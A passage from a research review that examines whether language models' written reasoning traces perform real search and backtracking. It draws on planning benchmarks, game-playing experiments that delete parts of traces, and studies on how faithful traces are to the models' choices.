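Travel between events on the same day is closer to the museum example. GPT-5.6 left too little travel time in 13.3% of the tasks and Qwen3-Next-80B in 93.8%. The agents could use a free tool that returned the exact travel time the scoring program required. Qwen3-Next used it in 95.6% of the tasks, more often than any other model, so access to the right number was not enough to prevent the error.

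*TREK* also includes 267 impossible tasks, divided equally among three causes:

- The request names a hotel, sight or type of car that does not exist.
- No direct flight connects two of the required cities.
- The budget is below the lowest possible cost.

GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of these tasks and gave the correct reason. This doesn't necessarily show that it can prove that no plan exists, which is one advantage of a systematic search. A single lookup is enough to reveal the first two causes, and the prompt lists all three and includes an instruction to search for named places before refusing.

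The third kind, budget problems, takes more work because the agent has to find the cheapest options and add them up. GPT-5.6 missed only eight impossible tasks in total, so it recognised at least 81 of the 89 with budget problems. Still, adding up minimum costs does not require trying one combination of bookings after another. A harder case would be a set of bookings that are each available but cannot fit into the same day. *TREK* leaves out conflicts over opening hours, so the 97% score is little evidence of whether GPT-5.6 could recognise one.

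The model also apparently refused or failed to submit a plan for some solvable tasks. *TREK* reports that it misjudged 4.4% of all 800 tasks, or about 35. Eight of those were impossible, which leaves about 27 solvable ones, or 5% of the solvable tasks.

### Switching reasoning on

In *TREK*'s only comparison of a reasoning model with an ordinary one, the reasoning model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, solved 6.6% of the solvable tasks, and the ordinary model, Kimi-K2.5, solved 17.1%. These are different versions of Moonshot's model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

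*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, testing nine models both with reasoning and with it switched off or set to a minimum. In the travel tasks, the agent plans a trip of two to seven days minute by minute, taking into account transport, meals, opening hours and a budget. In the shopping tasks, it chooses products and coupons to meet a list of requirements at the lowest total price. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which everything was correct, averaged over four runs.

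| Model | Travel, reasoning off | Travel, on | Shopping, off | Shopping, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 6.7 | 22.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 43.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 7.6 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.0 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 42.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.2 | 27.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 40.8 |
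| Qwen-Plus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 34.1 |

Reasoning helped seven of the nine models on travel planning. The gains were tiny for DeepSeek and GLM and very large for GPT-5.2. This is strong evidence that reasoning can improve an itinerary, but it doesn't show whether the model searched over the linked bookings together or just made fewer separate mistakes.

GPT-5.2's detailed scores are compatible with fewer separate mistakes. A correct travel plan has to pass eight groups of general checks, such as opening hours and cost calculation, and meet all of the traveller's personal requests. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's average pass rate on the eight groups rose from 54.3% to 88.5%, and the share of plans that met every personal request rose from 29.9% to 83.3%. If all these results were independent, the expected shares of fully correct plans would be

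$$0.543^8 \times 0.299 \approx 0.2\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.885^8 \times 0.833 \approx 31\%$$

The actual shares were 0.4% and 35.0%. The increase could therefore come from getting each part right more often, without any new way of handling linked choices, though better joint search could also be why each part improved.

The improvement did not always come from gathering more information. With reasoning on, Claude 4.5 Opus made slightly fewer tool calls per travel task (73 instead of 80) but solved more than three times as many tasks, so it must have made better use of what it found. GPT-5.2, by contrast, made about 224 tool calls per task at its highest reasoning setting.

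Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning, 80 of them on travel. They found that problems with the plan as a whole were the most common and concluded that agents still lack robust backtracking. This category includes overlapping activities and days that don't connect, but it also includes plans with too many similar restaurants, which an agent could fix by replacing one restaurant. Zhang and colleagues counted errors in the results; to show that backtracking failed, they would also need to report how often the agent returned to an earlier booking and what it changed.

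### When the traveller takes back a request

*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model revises a travel plan it has already made. In conversations of up to 15 turns, a simulated traveller adds, changes or withdraws requirements. The strict score counts only plans that meet every constraint.

Reasoning usually helps here too. It raised GPT-5.2's strict score from 0.5% to 18.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 2.3% to 10.5%, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.0% without reasoning and 2.8% with it.

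One set of conversations requires something close to backtracking. The traveller makes two to four requests that cannot be met, then withdraws each of them and returns to an earlier version. The model has to undo the change while keeping the rest of the plan intact. Every model scored zero on this set under strict scoring, including GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which scored 14% on another set of long conversations.

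The task is easier than real backtracking in one respect, because the traveller says which request to withdraw, whereas in a search the model would have to work out which choice caused the problem. Every model scored zero on the conversations with withdrawn requests, but this is weak evidence about undoing choices in particular, because every model also scored zero on a set with vague and shifting requests, where the difficulty was understanding what the traveller wanted. Under looser scoring, which forgives a few violations, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 18% of the conversations with withdrawn requests and 20% of the vague ones.

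Shen and colleagues also tested the models with the requirements presented in a single turn. On the two hardest sets, the models scored more than 20 percentage points higher this way than in the conversations, again under looser scoring. Revising a plan was apparently harder than making a new one. Similarly, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on Bridges puzzles after a wrong opening than from an empty board. The conversations also contain more text to keep track of, which may explain part of the difference.

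### Reinforcement learning on itineraries

Shen and colleagues then trained two older Qwen2.5 models on this kind of conversation. The training had to start from correct examples, but DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning produced only about 500 fully correct ones in 120,000 attempts. Three rounds of feedback on its errors raised the number to about 9,000, and Shen and colleagues kept about 3,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning.

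During reinforcement learning, the basic reward for each turn was the share of constraints that the plan met, or zero if the plan was not feasible. The training method, GTPO, adjusts this reward and subtracts the previous turn's reward, so the model gains mainly from improving the plan. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 3% on easy conversations after fine-tuning and 21% after GTPO. The 14-billion-parameter model had a strict score of 4% after fine-tuning, which stayed at 4% with a reward based only on the last turn and rose to 13% with GTPO.

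Rewarding improvement may also discourage some useful revisions. In the three-meeting problem, the strict patcher failed because it accepted only changes that reduced the number of clashes. GTPO similarly gives little credit for a plan that is no better than the last one, even if it is a step towards a solution. But the reward applies to whole turns, so the model can still try worse versions and discard them before it replies.

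Ning, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTravel*, use a stricter reward to train travel agents for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Their agent searches saved results for flights, trains, hotels, routes and sights, so repeating a search during training gives a consistent answer. Two checkers, both based on DeepSeek-R1, then judge the finished plan. The first checks whether the times and places are feasible and whether the plan meets the request. The second compares the plan with the result of each search. The reward is 1 if the plan passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

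In a three-month trial in DiDi's business travel app, the agent's itineraries were 82% accurate. Ning and colleagues also report that their training made models as small as Qwen3-32B better at planning trips than o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. An all-or-nothing outcome reward can therefore produce a useful travel planner, at least when the model first learns from good examples, which here were successful traces from DeepSeek-R1. If the trained agent backtracks, it may have learned this by imitating those traces before reinforcement learning began.

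Ning and colleagues describe an agent that checks and refines its earlier steps. If every attempt at a request fails during training, their method stores the request and the agent tries it again later. This addresses a weakness of GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a group of equally bad answers. But the agent starts the stored request from the beginning rather than returning to an earlier choice within the same plan.

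Like other outcome rewards, this one can reinforce backtracking only indirectly. The 82% accuracy also scores finished itineraries, so it doesn't measure how far back the agent's revisions reach. The relevant cases are itineraries where a late flight gets the traveller to the only available hotel after check-in closes. An agent that backtracks would change the flight rather than patch the plan by searching for more hotels.

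## Four-in-a-row: whether written search decides the choice

A trace can contain a search that did not decide the answer. The trees that Li and colleagues built from zebra puzzle traces can't show whether this happened, because they record only what the model wrote. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far, using four-in-a-row, in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They compared models' moves with the lookahead in their traces, then deleted parts of the traces to see whether the moves changed.

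### From a trace to a tree

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. Chen and colleagues chose it because models have probably seen little of it in training, whereas they might play chess partly from memory. They had 27 models play each other in 1,404 games. Only 14 of the models exposed their full reasoning, and these produced 9,696 traces.

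GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered, the second holds the opponent's replies it anticipated, and so on. A person also turned 140 of the traces into trees, which had an average similarity of 0.956 to GPT-5's, where 1 means identical.

The trees were shallow, with average maximum depths ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models. Human players search an estimated four to six moves deep, but that estimate comes from a model fitted to their moves, not from anything they wrote. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, looking further ahead had no measurable effect on winning.

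### Two branches, two choices

To find out how the trees related to the moves, Chen and colleagues fitted four rules. All four score a board by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a line, with separate weights for each pattern. They differ in which boards they score:

- The **no-tree** rule ignores the trace and scores the board after every legal move.
- The **myopic** rule scores the board after each first move in the tree and ignores everything deeper.
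- The **full-tree** rule scores the boards at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best option available.
- The **discount** rule mixes the myopic and full-tree scores.

Suppose a trace covers moves A and B, with two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the model, so the opponent picks the reply with the lower score.

| First move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
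|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 4 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |

The myopic rule favours A, which looks better at first. The full-tree rule favours B, because A allows a damaging reply. In this tree, the discount rule gives a first move $s$ the value

$$V(s) = (1 - \gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $h(s)$ is the score right after the move, $s'$ runs over the boards after the replies, and $\gamma$ is the weight on lookahead. A is worth $5 - 9\gamma$ and B is worth $3 - \gamma$, so the rule switches to B once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25.

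Each rule picks a move with probability proportional to $e^{V}$. Here the myopic rule picks A 88% of the time, and the full-tree rule picks B more than 99% of the time. Many such choices can therefore show which rule fits a model better.

### The myopic rule fits better

Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to 13 of the 14 models because the other had too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13. When the two rules predicted different moves, only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule was right on 512. The fitted value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model.

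The way the boards were scored could have caused this result, since the scoring used patterns from research on human players. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns. The myopic rule still fitted every model better, but $\gamma$ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for two settings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A $\gamma$ of 0.44 would be enough to change the choice in the two-branch example, so "ignores deeper moves" is too strong a description of at least one model.

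The comparison also disadvantages the full-tree rule because the trees are incomplete. If a trace explores replies to A but none to B, the rule scores A by its worst reply and B by its own value, with no replies considered. A model that looks ahead mostly at the moves it is inclined to play would therefore often seem to act against its own search. Chen and colleagues checked that their method can tell the two rules apart in simulated data, but this doesn't remove the problem, since a model may use its lookahead in a way that neither rule describes.

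### Deleting the chosen branch

The deletion experiment does not depend on scoring the board. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph in traces from three models by which first move it belonged to and how far ahead it looked. Chen and colleagues then removed some paragraphs, gave the model its edited trace, closed the reasoning section and had it choose a move immediately. The table shows how often the move changed.

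| What the edited trace lacked | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) | Model 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision and largest unchosen branch | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Final decision and whole chosen branch | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| The same, with first-step paragraphs restored | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also restored | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Removing only the final decision from the written reasoning changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns, so the models were not just copying their last sentence. The analysis of the chosen move clearly affected the choice, but most of that effect came from the paragraphs that discussed only the move itself. Restoring the paragraphs that looked further ahead made almost no further difference.

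This is good evidence that the text influences the move. It is weaker evidence that the lookahead had no influence, because a paragraph about the first step can contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking ahead. Suppose a trace explores three replies to a move and then states in its last paragraph that the move is safe. That paragraph names only the first move, so the experiment restores it, and the model can use the conclusion without the analysis behind it.

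The "deeper" paragraphs were also a narrow selection. In the detailed procedure, Chen and colleagues restored paragraphs that simulated only the opponent's replies and left out those that mixed moves from different depths. Many traces had little lookahead to remove.

The models also kept the same move in 40–68% of turns after the whole branch analysing it was deleted. They could have found it again from the board or from the opening paragraphs, which often list threats. Deleting the largest rejected branch had almost no effect, but the favourable analysis of the chosen move was still there to support the same choice, so this result doesn't show that rejected alternatives are irrelevant.

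### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, all of which could be partly true. A transformer may be bad at passing values back up a tree when the relevant sentences are scattered across a long trace. Models may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing the positions at the ends of branches. Or they may give distant positions less weight because they predict them unreliably.

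If the last explanation is correct, it would be sensible for the model to ignore positions many moves ahead. Its errors about the board would accumulate with each simulated move, so acting on its predictions could do more harm than ignoring them, much as unreliable dead-end detectors harmed the 3-SAT search in Phua and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could test this by supplying the correct board after each simulated move and checking whether deeper analysis begins to affect the model's choice.

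Chen and colleagues also suggest that nothing pushes models to stop writing lookahead they don't use. They propose rewarding models for acting on their lookahead as well as for the outcome.

### When the choice settles

Even if the end of a trace adds little, the model's choice may have changed earlier in the trace. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to cross a 9×9 grid, collecting a key to open a locked door on the way. Before each move, it wrote a trace and then chose up, down, left or right. Okcu and colleagues took the traces of 1,276 decisions, cut each at about 77 points, and made the model choose a move at each cut.

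In the first tenth of the trace, the model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. By the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The model's favoured move changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. The model usually stated its decision later, a median of 523 tokens after settling on it.

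The model therefore revised its choice during the first half of the trace, rather than choosing at the start and then justifying that choice. But some of the early switches may be noise between options with almost equal probabilities. They also rarely followed the correction of a factual mistake. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its current situation, such as whether it held the key, before and after each of 682 changes of favoured move. The correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 cases. A solver that backtracks should change its choice because it has learned something. The answers showed little sign of this, although these questions could not detect a discovery about where a path leads.

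Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another. The model then gave the move that went with the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60–0.67, against 0.13–0.17 for the original move. Adding a single sentence that declared the model's second-favourite move correct changed the choice every time when the model's confidence was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases. The text therefore strongly affects the choice, but a bare assertion can have this effect without any search. This supports the suspicion that the first-step paragraphs in four-in-a-row affected the choice through the verdicts they stated.

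### Checking an answer after finding it

In mathematics, models also write a great deal after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five problem sets. They located every point where a trace reached a possible final answer and treated the text after the first such answer as reflection.

More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Corrections were rare partly because the first answer was often already right, but the small gain in accuracy shows that the models left most of their wrong answers uncorrected.

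Kang and colleagues then trained two models on traces cut off after anywhere from one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the longest traces gave accuracy about four points higher than training on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, so the extra reflection did not teach the models to correct themselves.

*First Try Matters* counts reflection only after the model has given a complete answer, so its results provide little evidence about backtracking. In the three-meeting example, a trace could put A at 9, fail at C, return to A and finish correctly, and none of this would count as reflection, but repairing a complete, faulty timetable would. The paper is therefore evidence that models rarely repair finished answers in mathematics, where a wrong answer may show no sign of being wrong, whereas a clash in a timetable is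 much easier to notice.

### Finding the right candidate

In four-in-a-row, which moves a model considered mattered more than how deeply it analysed them. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Go problems where the player must save or capture a group of stones. They tested models on 600 problems at three levels of difficulty. The models picked the first move from four options in one version and had to find it themselves in the other. For comparison, they ran a search program without learned guidance (MCTS) and KataGo, a Go program whose neural network guides its search, each with 200 simulations per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves.

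| Solver | Easy, four options | Easy, open | Hard, four options | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3 | 17.0 | 33.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| MCTS | 33.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| KataGo | 97.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 43.0 |

Without the options, the models often never considered the right move or abandoned it after a brief look. Bai and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is how models divide their effort among candidate moves. But random guessing among four options would score 25%, so on the hard problems the models could barely recognise the right move even when the prompt listed it. In failed traces, the models also misread coordinates and lost track of the board, which would undermine any search.

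Their measure of search efficiency gives most weight to how little text goes into wrong branches and the rest to how soon the right move appears, so it also rewards knowing the answer early. A model that considered only the right move would score close to the maximum, and higher than one that carefully refuted three wrong moves first. The measure therefore mixes good intuition with good search, and its close relation to accuracy partly comes from how the measure is defined.

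*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes traces more neutrally, and Chen and colleagues based their measure of tree similarity on it. It turns a trace into a tree of partial solutions and records the order in which the model visits them, labelling each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. One of its measures, jump distance, counts the steps in the tree between one attempted solution and the next. In the game of 24, the distance is two if the model changes only the last of the three operations, and six if it starts again from the first. This shows how far back the model went, but a distance of six could mean either a reasoned return to the first choice or a fresh start.

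On the game of 24, reasoning models beat the ordinary models they came from by trying more solutions of more varied kinds, though each attempt was about as likely to succeed as one by the ordinary models. Zeng and colleagues also followed two models through reinforcement learning. Jump distance rose in the model trained on the game of 24 and fell in the one trained on mathematics problems, where a single line of reasoning usually suffices. The reward appears to strengthen wide-ranging search only where it helps. This fits the Countdown experiments, but it doesn't show that the written attempts caused the final answer.

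### Traps for a solver that looks one step ahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, go further and argue that step-by-step reasoning is itself a greedy procedure. Their main tests use networks of facts, in which an agent answers a question by following links from one fact to the next. They set traps, links that look best at the first step but lead away from the answer, and compared four ways of choosing links:

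| Method | Chose a trap at the first step (%) | Recovered after first error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next link | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Several best-looking paths kept open (beam search) | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Short lookahead | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 29.7 |

FLARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, simulates several continuations, has a language model compare them, and uses the results to revise the value of the first step. It then commits to one step and plans again. When they forced every method to start with a correct link, the differences between the methods disappeared. When they forced every method to start with a trap, all of them failed. A bad first choice, like putting A at 9, therefore caused most of the failures.

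The experiment shows what happens when an agent chooses by local scores. It doesn't show that a reasoning model chooses this way, because an outside program imposed the choice at every step, whereas a reasoning model can revisit earlier choices in a long trace. Wang and colleagues' results in ALFWorld, a simulated household, suggest that training can narrow the gap. An agent trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting completed 77.4% of the tasks, compared with 77.8% for an untrained agent using FLARE.

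### Correct paths from the wrong search

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) take the most sceptical view. In *Position*, they argue that the steps in a trace need not mean what they appear to mean, and that researchers should stop treating the text before an answer as a record of thinking. They accept that the text improves accuracy, but object to assuming that its steps lead logically to the answer and that users can judge the answer by reading them. They also reject the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, because writing "aha" only adds that word to the model's context.

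In *Beyond Semantics*, the main evidence of Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) comes from transformers they trained from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search algorithm A\*, and the correct path. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left, so it leaves a corridor whenever another looks more promising. Because its rules are exact, a program can check every step of a trace.

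Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, where each maze had its own correct path but the search trace from another maze. They then trained all the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The table shows each model's accuracy on the kind of maze it had trained on, and how often the trace was valid when the path was correct.

| Maze type | Traces in training | Correct paths before GRPO (%) | Valid traces before (%) | Correct paths after (%) | Valid traces after (%) |
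|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9 | 97.1 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Cave-like | Matching | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces found only 10.0% of the paths, so traces helped even when they described another maze. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was high when all the traces matched or all were swapped, and dipped when training mixed the two. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely.

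The swapped models show that a model can write a convincing search that contributes no relevant steps and still answer correctly. The cave-like mazes bear more directly on reinforcement learning, because there the outcome reward raised accuracy by 33 points while valid traces became rarer. However, one illegal step invalidates a whole trace. If a trace has 500 steps, a drop from 81% to 43% in valid traces means that errors rose from about one in 2,400 steps to one in 600, so most of the search may still have been sound.

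These models also learned from unusual data. A model trained only on irrelevant traces would probably learn to ignore them, whereas a released reasoning model has learned from many traces that do lead to their answers. In Chen and colleagues' deletion experiment, removing the chosen branch changed up to 60% of moves, which rules out the strongest version of the sceptical view for the models they tested. Okcu and colleagues' transplants rule it out for their models too. But both experiments are consistent with the more moderate position that Kambhampati and colleagues defend. The verdicts in the text can influence a model's choice even if the written steps did not produce those verdicts.

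### From a game move to a timetable

The four-in-a-row results may not apply to problems with coupled constraints. A player chooses one move and sees the new board before choosing the next, so a short-sighted choice can still win the game. In a timetable or a zebra puzzle, the answer must contain every choice and they must all fit together, so a model can't ignore later choices the way a player following the myopic rule ignores later moves.

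Lookahead is also more reliable in constraint problems. Evaluating a game move requires guessing how the opponent will reply, but if A and C both need the 9 o'clock slot, they will certainly clash. Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models sensibly discount distant predictions would therefore apply less, provided the model keeps track of its partial assignment. That is difficult in long puzzle traces, which could make models rely on local choices again.

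*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports the closest existing test on other problems. It took traces that ended in wrong answers, deleted a failed branch, and had the model continue eight times from what was left. Accuracy rose by roughly 8–14%, so a written dead end can apparently keep influencing the model after it has moved on, and make its answers worse. The result may not hold for successful traces, where a failed branch could have helped the model avoid the same mistake.

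### Deleting a dead end

No study here has run the equivalent test on coupled constraints, but the three-meeting example shows how it could work. Suppose a model puts A at 9, tries B at 10 and 11, finds that C clashes each time, and writes that A cannot be at 9. The researcher stops the trace there, before it names a new time for A. Stopping later would give the answer away, just as the favourable analysis of the chosen move remained when Chen and colleagues deleted a rejected branch. The model then continues from one of four versions:

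| Version of the trace | If the written search guides the choice |
|---|---|
| Unedited | The model seldom puts A at 9 again |
| Failed attempt and verdict both deleted | It often puts A at 9 again |
| Failed attempt deleted, verdict kept | It seldom puts A at 9 again |
| Unrelated passage of the same length deleted | It seldom puts A at 9 again |

The main measure is whether the model repeats the rejected choice. Final accuracy would be less informative, because a model with enough tokens could enter the same dead end, leave it and still finish correctly. The last version checks that the editing itself doesn't disrupt the model.

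If the model avoids 9 even with both the failed attempt and the verdict deleted, it did not need the written dead end. It may have deduced from C's only possible time that A must move. A problem with three meetings is therefore too easy, and a real test would need larger problems on which the model usually makes the wrong first choice when it starts from scratch. If deletion makes the model repeat the choice *less* often, the failed attempt was leading the model back to that choice, as in the traces that ended in wrong answers.

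If the version that keeps only the verdict works as well as the full trace, that would not be evidence against search, since a conventional solver also needs to remember only which choices failed. Another version could replace the true verdict with a false one, that A cannot be at 10. A model that checks the constraints should reject the false verdict, while one that follows any confident sentence, as gpt-oss-20b often did in the grid, would return to 9.

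Researchers could run the same test on a model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same edited traces. If reinforcement learning teaches the model to use its dead ends, deleting them should have a larger effect after training. If accuracy rose but this effect did not, that would suggest the model had improved in some other way, such as making better first choices.
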